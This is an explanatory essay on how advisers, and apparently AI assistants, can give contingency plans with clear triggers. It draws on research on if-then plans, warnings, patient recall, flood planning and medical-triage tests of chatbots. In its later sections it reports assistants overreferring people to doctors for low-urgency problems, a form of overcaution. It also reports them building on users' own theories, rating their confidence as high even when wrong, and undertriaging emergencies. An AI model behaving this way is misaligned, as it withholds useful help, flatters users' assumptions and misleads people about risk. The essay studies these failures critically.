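Students made better decisions when a recommendation came with the probability of freezing. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a later version of the game in which all but a control group got recommendations and some also got the probability. When the computer used the correct cut-off, students who saw both had an expected cost of \$991 a day, compared with \$1,050 for those who saw only the recommendation and a best possible figure of \$920. Students who saw the probability also followed the recommendation more closely.

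The computer's recommendation differs from a contingency plan in important ways. It was a new verdict every evening, without a condition that the students could check for themselves. They also had weeks of virtual false alarms to put them off, whereas someone with a bumped head may get only one plan. Still, the results are a good reason to put the odds in the plan instead of choosing between them. In the illness example, an adviser could say:

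> About 1 in 50 people with these symptoms has something serious. I'd stay at home for now and go to A&E if vomiting started. If you'd rather not take that chance, it's reasonable to go now.

This works only if the "1 in 50" is roughly right. The figure should come from data on what happened to people with the same symptoms, not from the model's confidence in its own answer, which is a different quantity and often unreliable. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. If the adviser has no reliable figure, it should leave the number out and keep the trigger.

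## What makes people act on a trigger?

A person can be given a well-chosen trigger and still forget it, or notice it and not act. In the illness example, if fewer than about 66% of people follow through, the plan is worse than telling everyone to go now. Psychologists, disaster researchers and hospital doctors have each studied some of what affects follow-through.

### If-then plans

People carry out their good intentions only about 53% of the time, according to *Implementation Intentions*, a research summary on the US National Cancer Institute's website. In experiments that succeeded in strengthening people's intentions, their behaviour changed by only a small-to-medium amount. A GP who frightens a patient into resolving to come back may therefore make the patient only somewhat more likely to return.

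The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed a different remedy, the implementation intention, which is a plan of the form "If X happens, I will do Y." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) describe the plan as letting a cue in the person's situation start the action. According to *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, the person becomes more ready to notice the cue, which then brings the action to mind. Someone who has already decided to ring for a taxi if they vomit doesn't have to think about the hospital queue when it happens at two in the morning.

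*Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants and found that plans improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect. A later meta-analysis of 642 tests found effects from 0.27 to 0.66 across thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Plans worked better when they had the if-then form, when people strongly wanted to reach the goal, and when they rehearsed the plan.

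A rough conversion shows what this could mean for follow-through. An effect of $d$ standard deviations multiplies the odds of acting by about

$$e^{\pi d/\sqrt{3}}$$

Starting from 53%, an effect of 0.65 would raise follow-through to 79%, comfortably more than the plan in the illness example needs.

The real effect may well be smaller. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a review of planning and health behaviour in which effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 when participants reported their own behaviour, but only from 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured it objectively. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) found an average effect of 0.31 across 42 studies. An effect of 0.31 would raise follow-through from 53% to 66%, just enough to break even, and an effect of 0.14 would raise it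 only to 59%.

Journals also prefer to publish experiments that worked, which may have inflated all of these averages. Breitwieser and Reinelt's paper is a registered report, so the journal reviewed their method before they had results. That makes it harder for them to choose an analysis because it gives a better result, but it can't add the experiments that other researchers never published.

A bigger problem for advisers is that these plans mostly served goals people already held. Most studies in the 2006 meta-analysis compared people who had a goal and a plan with people who had only the goal. The mechanism also depends on the goal, because people notice the cue more easily once the goal is active. Someone who wants to exercise more probably thinks about that goal most days, but someone who has just learned from a chatbot that their head injury is probably minor may stop thinking about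 it.

Someone given a plan for a medical emergency does still want to survive. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005) report that if-then plans have also helped with things people do rarely, such as going for cancer screening. The findings would probably carry over better if the adviser got the person to make the plan their own, for instance by asking, "If you're sick tonight, how will you get to hospital?"

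### Storm warnings and false alarms

A public warning is like an adviser's plan in that someone else writes it and the recipient may not have been thinking about the danger. Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed the research on warnings in 1990 and concluded that people respond better when a warning specifies the place, the time and exactly what to do, and comes from a source they believe.

People often don't act on a trigger immediately. They ring relatives, look out of the window and see what the neighbours are doing. In Michael Lindell and Ronald Perry's model of how people respond to hazards, people delay because they first try to answer a series of questions, such as whether the threat is real, whether they need to protect themselves and whether they need to do it now.

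A good trigger settles some of these questions in advance. "If you vomit, go to A&E straight away" specifies what to do and when. But if the person asks their partner whether this counts, the partner may say it was probably something they ate. If the plan is in writing and includes the reason for the trigger, the partner can read it too.

People may also stop responding if they keep acting on warnings and nothing happens. Trainor (2015) describes how the US National Weather Service scores its tornado warnings. Two of its measures are the probability of detection (POD) and the false alarm ratio (FAR):

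$$\text{POD} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}} \qquad \text{FAR} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}}$$

A hit is a tornado that forecasters warned about, and a miss is one that they didn't.

The evidence on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared different parts of the United States and found more deaths and injuries where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) studied residents of the Southeast and found that the false alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether they took protective action. Residents didn't know the ratio and thought warnings were more accurate than they are. Those who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

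Casualties are a more convincing outcome than people's accounts of their own behaviour, but places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for other reasons, such as having more mobile homes. The effect of false alarms therefore seems possible but unproven.

Contingency plans produce a lot of false alarms. In the illness example, 116 people see the trigger and go to hospital, and 98 of them turn out to be fine, a false alarm ratio of 84%. In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80% of tornado warnings were false in the deadly season of 2011, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Someone who asks an assistant about every ache might become cynical. The adviser could tell the person in advance that most people who go in with this symptom turn out to be fine, but that they should still go.

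### How much do patients remember?

People can't act on a trigger they have forgotten or never understood. For *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020) observed doctors discharging 483 patients from an emergency department in Delft. The doctors mentioned reasons to come back in only 63% of cases, although nurses covered some of the others while fitting casts. Among patients who had a normal discharge and heard these reasons, 41% couldn't fully repeat them immediately afterwards. In *Evaluation of Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a study of 90 patients, only 18% fully understood when to return, and more than half had trouble with medical words.

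For *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?* (2021), Siegrist, Mata and colleagues recorded doctors in Basel as they discharged 196 people with chest or abdominal pain. The doctors made 39 separate statements on average. Patients recalled 28% of them straight away and 18% a week later. Those who were told about any warning signs heard about five statements on them, and recalled 1.4 straight away and 0.8 a week later.

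Longer lists are harder to remember in full. *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* cites a review from the 1960s in which 82% of patients who heard two statements could recall both, but only 3% of those who heard seven or more could recall them all. That is partly because a longer list gives people more chances to forget something. It would be more worrying if each extra item made the others harder to remember.

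A study from a family practice in Slovenia suggests that people may remember each instruction less well when they are given more of them (Selic, Svab and colleagues, 2011, *What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?*). All 250 patients could repeat their instructions as they left. At their next visit, about seven weeks later on average, 17% of those given two instructions had forgotten at least one, compared with 53% of those given three and 71% of those given four. If people given three had remembered each one as well as people given two, only about 24% would have forgotten any. But the doctor didn't choose the number of instructions at random, and patients who needed four may have had more complicated problems.

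The Basel data are more reassuring, because immediately after the talk, patients recalled about one more statement for every six extra the doctor made. Longer talks left people with slightly more information, although they remembered a smaller share of what they heard. Advisers would most like to know whether adding a tenth warning sign makes someone forget the first, but neither study tested this.

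Siegrist and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to one of two short courses. One taught them to organise what they said like a book, with a table of contents and chapter headings, and the other taught empathy. The doctors who learned to organise gave warning signs to 84 of 85 patients, compared with 79 of 111 for the other group. Patients who heard the warning signs remembered about the same number either way, so the structure seems to have helped the doctors' memory more than the patients'. Structure may help novices more. *Effects of Physicians’ Information Giving on Patient Outcomes* describes an experiment in which students played the patients. Structured talk improved their recall by 17% overall, and by 42% among those who knew least about medicine.

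The Basel study also gives a rare figure for how much advice patients follow. A month later, patients said they had followed 39% of the recommendations if their doctor had learned to organise information, and 27% if the doctor had trained in empathy. Both are well below 66%. However, the figures cover all recommendations, including tedious ones, and a person who starts vomiting after a head injury has a much more pressing reason to act. Patients who forgot a recommendation also may not have reported following it.

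Asking people to repeat the plan in their own words, a technique called teach-back, helps them remember it. In Delft, nurses did this with the second half of the patients and corrected any mistakes. Right afterwards, 8% of these patients couldn't fully repeat the reasons to return, compared with 41% of the first half. After two to four days, the figures were 30% and 51%. These later figures are a better guide because the first test came right after the rehearsal, but the study wasn't randomised. Teach-back took an average of 1 minute 39 seconds. A chatbot could easily do it, though many users would find it annoying for a minor injury.

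Writing things down may help too. *Patient Discharge Instructions in the Emergency Department and Their Effects on Comprehension* (Hoek, Anker and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies and found average recall of 47% for spoken instructions, 58% for written ones and 67% for video, but the results varied so much between studies that these differences could be due to chance. Hospital leaflets are also often written at least four school grades above the recommended reading level, according to *Improving Patient Understanding of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Russell, Jacobson and Pavlic, 2024).

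A person who still has the chat on their phone only needs to remember that it contains a list of warning signs and suspect that a symptom might be on it. That is much easier than remembering every sign, but someone who is confused, or who has forgotten that confusion is a warning sign, may never look.

### When an institution fixes the trigger

Some organisations agree in advance what will set off a response, what the response will be and who will pay for it, so that they don't have to rely on anyone's memory. Humanitarian agencies call this anticipatory action. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a case from July 2020, when the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) sent money to poor families along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh just before a flood peaked.

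WFP used two triggers. It would start preparing if forecasts ten days ahead showed a more than 50% chance that the river would exceed a one-in-five-year flow for three days running. It would pay if the five-day forecast put the water 85 cm above the government's danger level. The first trigger was met on 4 July, and staff began ringing families to check their details. The second was met on 11 July, and the first payments went out three days later. 23,434 households received 4,500 taka each, enough for about two weeks of food. The previous year, similar payments had arrived about 100 days after the flood's peak.

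The table compares families that WFP paid with similar families that it didn't. The right-hand column adds the estimated effect of the payment to the figure for unpaid families.

| Outcome | Unpaid families | Paid families |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate three meals on the day before the survey, about three months later | 80% | 84% |
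| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The last result is the most striking, but it relies on what people in a smaller survey remembered five months later. The evaluation also wasn't a randomised trial. The unpaid families were on the same lists of vulnerable households but didn't have a working account with the one payment company that WFP used. They had slightly less schooling and may have differed in ways nobody measured. Because they got no money from this scheme, the comparison can't show whether paying early is better than paying the same amount soon after a flood.

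WFP followed through very well, and 92% of the families it meant to pay said they had received the money. But even with the money, about four in ten did nothing to prepare. Many may not have known what was coming, since WFP's calls hadn't mentioned a flood and only 60% of unpaid families had received an early warning. Pople and colleagues can't tell whether the payment helped because families could afford to act or because its arrival served as a warning. If the cash made the difference, advisers can draw the same lesson as from delayed prescriptions, that people act more readily when they already have what they need.

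Flood planners also use triggers that may take decades to occur. Marjolijn Haasnoot, a Dutch water researcher, and her colleagues developed a well-known method in which planners map out several possible sequences of flood defences, or pathways. They then watch signposts, such as the rate of sea-level rise, to see when to move from one pathway to another. Each defence has a tipping point, after which it no longer gives enough protection. Planners can't wait for that point, because the next defence takes years to build, so

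$$t_{\text{decide}} = t_{\text{tipping point}} - t_{\text{lead}}$$

where $t_{\text{lead}}$ is the time needed to prepare and build.

London has had a plan of this kind since 2012. According to *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), its options for the end of the century include improving the Thames Barrier, adding places to store floodwater, and building a new barrier with or without locks. Officials check indicators such as the condition of the defences every five years and update the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. They are also preparing to choose an option by a deadline of 2040, although that date may change, according to the agency's *Aims and objectives* for the plan.

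Upgrading the defences will take significantly longer than planners had thought, and some need raising earlier, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project*. When building takes longer, planners have to decide earlier, even if the sea rises exactly as predicted.

The same calculation applies to a person who lives an hour from the nearest hospital. They need to leave at an earlier stage of the illness than someone who lives next door, so their trigger should be a milder symptom. But a long journey also makes each false alarm a bigger burden, which is a reason to choose a more severe symptom. Which consideration matters more depends on how fast the illness could get worse.

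### Missed cases or false alarms?

Anyone who sets a trigger on a sliding scale has to choose between missing more serious cases and causing more false alarms. Suppose the symptom in the illness example is a headache, and the adviser chooses how bad it must be before the person goes to hospital. The percentages of people who reach each level are invented, apart from the middle row, which matches the earlier example. As before, 20 of the 1,000 people are seriously ill, and everyone follows the plan.

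| Go to hospital if the headache is | Serious cases that reach this level | Harmless cases that reach it | Serious cases missed | Needless trips | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild or worse | 95% | 40% | 1 | 392 | 701 |
| Bad or worse | 90% | 10% | 2 | 98 | 496 |
| Unbearable | 60% | 1% | 8 | 10 | 942 |

The middle threshold, a "bad" headache, is the best of the three because a missed illness is as bad as 100 trips. Lowering the threshold to "mild" saves one more person but causes 294 more needless trips, which would be worthwhile only if a missed illness were worse than about 305 trips. Waiting for an unbearable headache avoids nearly all the false alarms but misses eight people.

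Changing a trigger's threshold cannot reduce both false alarms and missed events. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2017 that when American tornado forecasters reduced their false alarms, they began to miss more storms. Only a better signal can reduce both errors. Bangladesh had one in its river forecasts, which are very accurate. False alarms would also have done little harm there, since the money would still have gone to poor families who needed food.

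WFP's two triggers suggest a way to reduce the trade-off. The early one was easier to set off but led only to phone calls, while the later one released the money. An adviser can likewise match an easy action to a mild symptom and a more demanding one to a severe symptom. For example, the plan could be to wake a flatmate and ask them to stay up for a while if a headache gets somewhat worse, and to go to hospital if vomiting starts.

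### Wording a trigger

Suppose a freelancer's client is late paying. If the advice is "Chase them if it drags on", the freelancer may let three months go by. A better trigger is "If the money isn't in your account by noon on Friday, send them this letter." It is observable, has a time limit, leads to one action and is the only trigger the freelancer has to remember. Research supports all four qualities, though some more than others.

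The case for observable triggers is fairly strong. If-then plans work by tying an action to a cue, and the larger meta-analysis found bigger effects for plans worded as if-then statements. A vague cue such as "if you get worse" leaves the person to decide whether it has occurred, when they may be tired or hoping that it hasn't. WFP could release the money quickly because it had agreed on a specific water level at a specific measuring station as the trigger.

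It is harder to say how few triggers a plan should have. Selic and colleagues recommend no more than two instructions per consultation, but the plan for a bumped head contains more than a dozen warning signs, and leaving some out could be dangerous. Research on plans people make for themselves is also inconclusive. In *The use and evaluation of self-regulation techniques can predict health goal attainment*, people with one or two plans for exercise were more likely to reach their goals than people with more, while the pattern for fruit and vegetables was the opposite, though less clear.

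A sensible compromise is to limit the number of different actions, not the number of signs. The adviser can list all the reasons to ring 999 together, with the most likely first, and tell the person to keep the list. If the person remembers only to check the list when anything changes, they can still find the rest.

Time limits have the least direct evidence. Warnings work better when they give a time, but it is usually the time the danger will arrive, not the time to stop waiting. The Thames plan has a deadline because a slow change may never produce an obvious moment to act. Adding a date to someone's plan takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even without a trial showing that it helps.

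Each trigger should lead to one action, because a choice makes the person start deliberating again. "Ring your GP or 111, or go to A&E if you're worried" gives someone three options and no way to choose between them at two in the morning. Evidence from both warnings and if-then plans favours a single, specific instruction. The plan should also arrange the means of acting beforehand, as written plans for asthma and COPD often do with medicines. The person with the bumped head could simply save the number of an all-night taxi firm.

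## What do AI assistants do now when they are unsure?

Instead of a clear contingency plan, an unsure assistant may give a single verdict, hedge, or list so many conditions that the person can't tell what to do now. Recent tests suggest that on medical questions, the usual problem is closest to listing too many conditions. Assistants often give conditional advice, but the answer tends to be long, and they may give it before asking about something that would change it. On questions about other people's behaviour, assistants more often settle on one explanation, hedge it, and then give advice as if it were true.

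None of these studies counted how many answers contained every part of a plan, so we have to infer the pattern from research with other aims. The models also change quickly, so results from 2024 may not hold for current ones.

### A reply about vomiting

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) includes a reply that ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5 Instant, gave on 9 July 2026 to the message "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning."

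The reply began with possible causes and the usual symptoms of food poisoning. It then gave advice to rest, take small sips of fluid and avoid greasy food, followed by seven reasons to seek urgent care that day, such as blood in the vomit, a fever above 39°C, or vomiting for more than 24 hours. Next, it said that food poisoning often improves within 24 to 48 hours. It ended with four numbered questions, including one about age and major medical conditions.

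This is most of a contingency plan, with a default action, an expected course, a time limit and triggers that a person could check. But Hua and colleagues suppose that the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection. The vomiting could then be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, and resting at home would be the wrong default action.

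The patient already knows they have diabetes, so the assistant could have asked about it first. The list of reasons for urgent care ends with "significant underlying medical conditions", but someone who thinks of their diabetes as a "sugar problem" may not realise that this applies to them. Someone who feels dreadful may also stop reading at the advice about toast and bananas, before they reach the list.

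Hua and colleagues then tested whether other models do the same. They wrote four scripts in which a patient starts with a vague message and later mentions a warning sign. In one, a person who thinks they have pulled a leg muscle turns out to have a swollen calf after a long journey, which suggests a blood clot. On 28 July 2026 they ran each script once with each of OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice in its first reply, before the patient had answered any questions.

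They repeated the conversations with a short instruction, part of which was to begin with the few questions most likely to change the urgency. With this instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice.

Twelve conversations based on four cases can't show how common the problem is. Giving some advice straight away can be reasonable, as Hua and colleagues accept. All three models also identified the danger once the patient revealed it. When the patient's first message was "chest hurt", all three responses began with emergency warning signs and included questions, even without the instruction. The models seem to do worse when a dangerous problem sounds harmless.

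The instruction also didn't get the models to ask the right question. In another test, an AI model played the patient and answered only what it was asked. The diabetes came up before the patient mentioned the skipped insulin in one of three conversations without the instruction, and in none with it. Asking several questions but missing the important one could be worse than asking none, because the patient may assume that the assistant has covered everything important. An assistant should probably ask its questions and also put the most dangerous exceptions at the top of the plan, in plain words such as "if you have diabetes, check your blood sugar now".

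Doctors found similar faults in older models. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), they judged 888 answers, nearly all from late 2024. They could mark an answer as problematic if it was unsafe or wrong, failed to ask an essential question, or left critical advice to the end of an overlong reply. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43.2% for Meta's Llama.

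### Where conversations break down

Real users may leave out details or misread the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to choose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

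When the models received the full description and worked alone, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, worse than people who used their own methods. The models were not very good at choosing the right care, even with the full description. Alone, they were right in 56.3% of cases. People using them were right in fewer than 44.2%, a much smaller gap than for naming conditions, and did about as well as people without them.

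Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Doctors learn to ask about symptoms that a patient wouldn't think to mention, but these models often didn't get the information they needed.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that users listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones from the models' suggestions.

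Small differences in wording sometimes led to opposite advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. AI assistants told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean told NPR's Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, that the advice differed because one user mentioned "the worst headache I've ever had". A contingency plan could have let the other user correct the mistake themselves, for example if the advice to lie down had come with "but call an ambulance if this is the worst headache of your life".

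Bean and colleagues ran the study between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. OpenAI told Riddle that it had since dealt with some of the concerns. Newer models may well ask better questions, but the people using them will still forget symptoms and skim long replies. The participants were also acting out a scenario and had to choose a single level of care. Someone who had sensibly decided to stay at home unless the pain got worse could not record that.

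### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of emergencies?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient reported someone else's opinion of the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

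It rated 33 of 64 emergencies (52%) as less urgent than they were. It also sent 65% of people with nonurgent problems to a doctor when they could have stayed at home.

However, the 52% is based on 64 versions of just four cases, which covered two illnesses. Of the 33 errors, 28 were about an asthma attack and five were about DKA. In a separate test of 128 textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health didn't undertriage any. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it has trouble when the urgency depends on how an illness is likely to develop. Those are also the cases in which an adviser most needs to say what should happen next.

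Remarks that played down the danger ("My friend said it's nothing serious") or exaggerated it also affected the advice. In cases where doctors considered two neighbouring options acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13% of answers with such a remark and 3% of answers without one. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and nearly all of the shifts that followed a remark stayed within the acceptable range. The remarks seem to have made the advice less stable more than they made it too relaxed.

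OpenAI told Riddle that the study didn't reflect how people really use ChatGPT. The objection has some merit, because the prompt required a single-letter answer even if the chatbot would normally ask a question. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this left no room for the "multicontingency advice" that an ordinary conversation might produce.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 60 cases. They couldn't get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they retested the cases but not the product. They used one version of each case and varied its wording and the kind of answer they asked for. The table gives the results for the four emergency cases.

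| Wording of the case | Form of answer | Scored as undertriage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

ChatGPT Health had undertriaged one of the same four versions, or 25%.

The 50% looks like the original finding, but many of these "errors" were contingency plans. When a patient had symptoms of DKA and no test results, the models typically recommended checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take any. This is good advice, and the last condition is especially useful because it covers patients who can't test themselves. For them, the plan means "go now", which Ramaswamy and colleagues considered correct.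 But the two AI models that scored the answers were instructed to ignore contingency advice, so they often counted the answer as "within 24 to 48 hours".

Scoring may not explain all the difference. In the asthma case with test results, every letter answer was "emergency department now", but the scorers found that recommendation in only seven or eight of 12 free-text answers. The models may have given milder advice in free text. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say their design can't separate this from the effect of scoring. In an earlier experiment of theirs with a different asthma case, the difference was reversed, with GPT-5.2 recommending emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but in only four of 25 letter answers.

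A conditional answer can also be poor advice. For the asthma case without test results, the models told the patient to be seen within hours at "urgent care or the emergency department". Someone who is struggling to breathe then has to choose between them. Doctors disagree about how urgent this case is. The three doctors on Ramaswamy's team called it an emergency, while the doctor who checked a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought same-day care was appropriate.

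The same study provides the best available estimate of how often assistants give conditional advice when they can answer freely. In 60% of 720 answers, the models advised more urgent care if something not yet known turned out to be true, and in 37% they asked the patient at least one direct question. Gemini 3 Flash asked one in 52% of its answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 17%. These figures come from keyword searches, so the 60% probably includes some answers whose conditions were vague.

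### How often is the answer just "see a doctor"?

An assistant that always recommends seeing a doctor does little to help a person decide whether to see one. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis (2026) put 227 real questions from online medical services to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 on 5 July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised consulting a professional, at least in some circumstances.

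Reis sorted the answers into five categories, from no disclaimer to an urgent referral. The middle category, advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist, worsen or change, is the closest to a contingency plan. The two categories above it are plain referrals ("You should make an appointment with your GP") and urgent ones.

The models did adjust to the urgency of the question. Only four of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions lacked a plain or urgent referral. But the models also referred many people who probably didn't need it. Reis defined low urgency as a problem for which online advice is enough to begin with, yet at least 177 of the 308 answers to low-urgency questions (57%) told the person to see a professional. That minimum assumes that, of the 135 answers with neither kind of referral among all 908, all but the four high-urgency ones were answers to low-urgency questions.

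This looks like a lot of overtriage, though we can't tell from the study how many of these answers also contained a plan. Reis counted only the strongest referral in each answer, so an answer that gave three precise triggers and then added "you should see your GP" was recorded as a plain referral. GPT-4o also did most of the rating, and it used the middle category less often than the doctors who checked a sample.

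Still, a referral is at least an action, so few of these answers were empty hedges. Newer models also rarely avoid the question. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, researchers put questions about breathing problems to Grok 4.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash and ChatGPT-5.5, and each model gave 150 answers. Between 1% and 4% of each model's answers contained no explicit recommendation about care.

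The three models differed more in how often they were wrong. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. They recognised every warning sign in 88%, 78% and 68% of these cases respectively. An assistant that misses a warning sign when writing a contingency plan might choose the wrong default action and also leave out the trigger that would have corrected it.

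### Does confidence drop when the answer is wrong?

An assistant could give contingency plans only when it is unsure. That would work only if it were usually less confident when it was wrong, and many models aren't. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on 112 written cases, asking for a level of urgency and a confidence rating. The chatbots rated their confidence as high 95.6% of the time, including in all 23 answers that rated an emergency as less urgent than it was.

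*ELICITED* (2026) tests models that gather information through conversation. In the worst errors, a model put a patient from the two most urgent of five levels into one of the two least urgent. Some models were no less confident than usual when they made these errors, but GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were. Those two are the newest models in any of these studies, although both developers have since released newer ones.

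This is encouraging, but an average drop in confidence doesn't mean that a model will flag every serious mistake, so the stakes are still a safer guide to when a plan is needed.

Irrelevant details can also change what an assistant does. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that even strong models change their recommendations when the patient's wording differs in ways that don't matter medically. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, which can display a banner with a crisis line, on a case about a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case, but when they added normal test results, it appeared in none.

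### Cold supervisors and unpaid debts

Outside medicine, hedged verdicts may be a bigger problem. For *What Did They Mean?* (2026), Yuan, Han and colleagues wrote 24 questions about situations that nobody could interpret with confidence, such as a supervisor who had been unusually cold in two meetings. In March 2025 they asked GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each question once.

In 63 of the 72 answers, the models recommended an action that assumed one explanation was correct. They often expressed doubt first, with words like "maybe" or "it seems", but organised the rest of the answer around one explanation. Gemini recommended such an action in all 24 of its answers, GPT-4o in 23 and Claude in 16. Claude most often used cautious language while still favouring one conclusion, doing so in 22 answers.

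The models also built on the user's own theory more often when the question was in the first person (36% of answers) than when it was about somebody else (19%). A person who already suspects that their supervisor dislikes them may therefore become more convinced of it without learning anything new.

Yuan and colleagues report that the other nine answers preserved the uncertainty, but the figures for each model imply that at most three did, because at least 69 settled on an interpretation in some way. One researcher also did all the coding and decided what counted as presupposing an explanation, and some of those decisions seem harsh. When a user asked whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it, Gemini suggested "a direct, but gentle, conversation", and Yuan and colleagues counted this as assuming that the friendship could recover. Asking about the money makes sense under either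 explanation, and it is probably the quickest way to find out which is true.

The models may do worse on such questions because there is less published advice for them to copy. For example, health services publish lists of warning signs for head injuries, but there is no similar list for a supervisor who seems cold. The models in this study are also older than most of those in the medical tests, so newer ones might do better.

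What Gemini's advice lacked, at least in the part that Yuan and colleagues quote, was anything about how to interpret the friend's response. A contingency plan would include that:

> I can't tell from this whether your friend forgot or is avoiding you. I'd send one friendly message asking for the £40 by Friday. If they pay or suggest another date, I'd assume they forgot. If you've heard nothing by the end of Friday, I'd ask once more in person and not lend them anything else until they've paid you back.

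## How could this behaviour be written into a specification?

An assistant is more likely to explain how to interpret a friend's silence if its developer asks for that kind of advice. Some developers publish a behaviour specification, a document on how their models should behave, and train the models to follow it. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Models don't always follow these documents. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o's compliance with the Model Spec was 72% and GPT-5.4 Thinking's was 87%.

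### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave its models a rule of thumb to "communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior". The less sure the model is, and the more harm a wrong answer could do, the more explicit it should be. This does not quite ask for a contingency plan. If doubt about a head injury ought to change what someone does tonight, the model presumably has some idea of what they should do differently, and it could tell them. But OpenAI's sample wordings were hedges such as "I'm not sure", "I think" and "It might be".

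OpenAI didn't want empty hedges either. In one of its examples, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. If the assistant replies only that the reason is hard to say and any answer is speculation, OpenAI counts that as a violation.

OpenAI also told its models not to state their uncertainty as a percentage unless asked. This is less of an obstacle to a good plan than it seems, because a plan's odds should come from data on similar cases rather than the model's own confidence.

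The rule on legal, medical and financial questions is more of a problem. OpenAI wanted models to give information "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional". Models also had to add a short disclaimer saying that the assistant isn't a professional, recommending professional help where appropriate, or both. OpenAI's sample recommendation, "you should seek medical help if…", is the beginning of a trigger, but a model could follow the rule by writing only "I'm not a doctor".

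OpenAI illustrated the rule with a user who gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly. The reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" (a drop in blood pressure on standing) violates the rule. The approved answer explains that this condition is the typical cause, lists some reasons for it and suggests standing up slowly. It then recommends seeing a doctor about "sudden, frequent, or severe dizziness", or if the person has a medical condition that could cause the symptoms.

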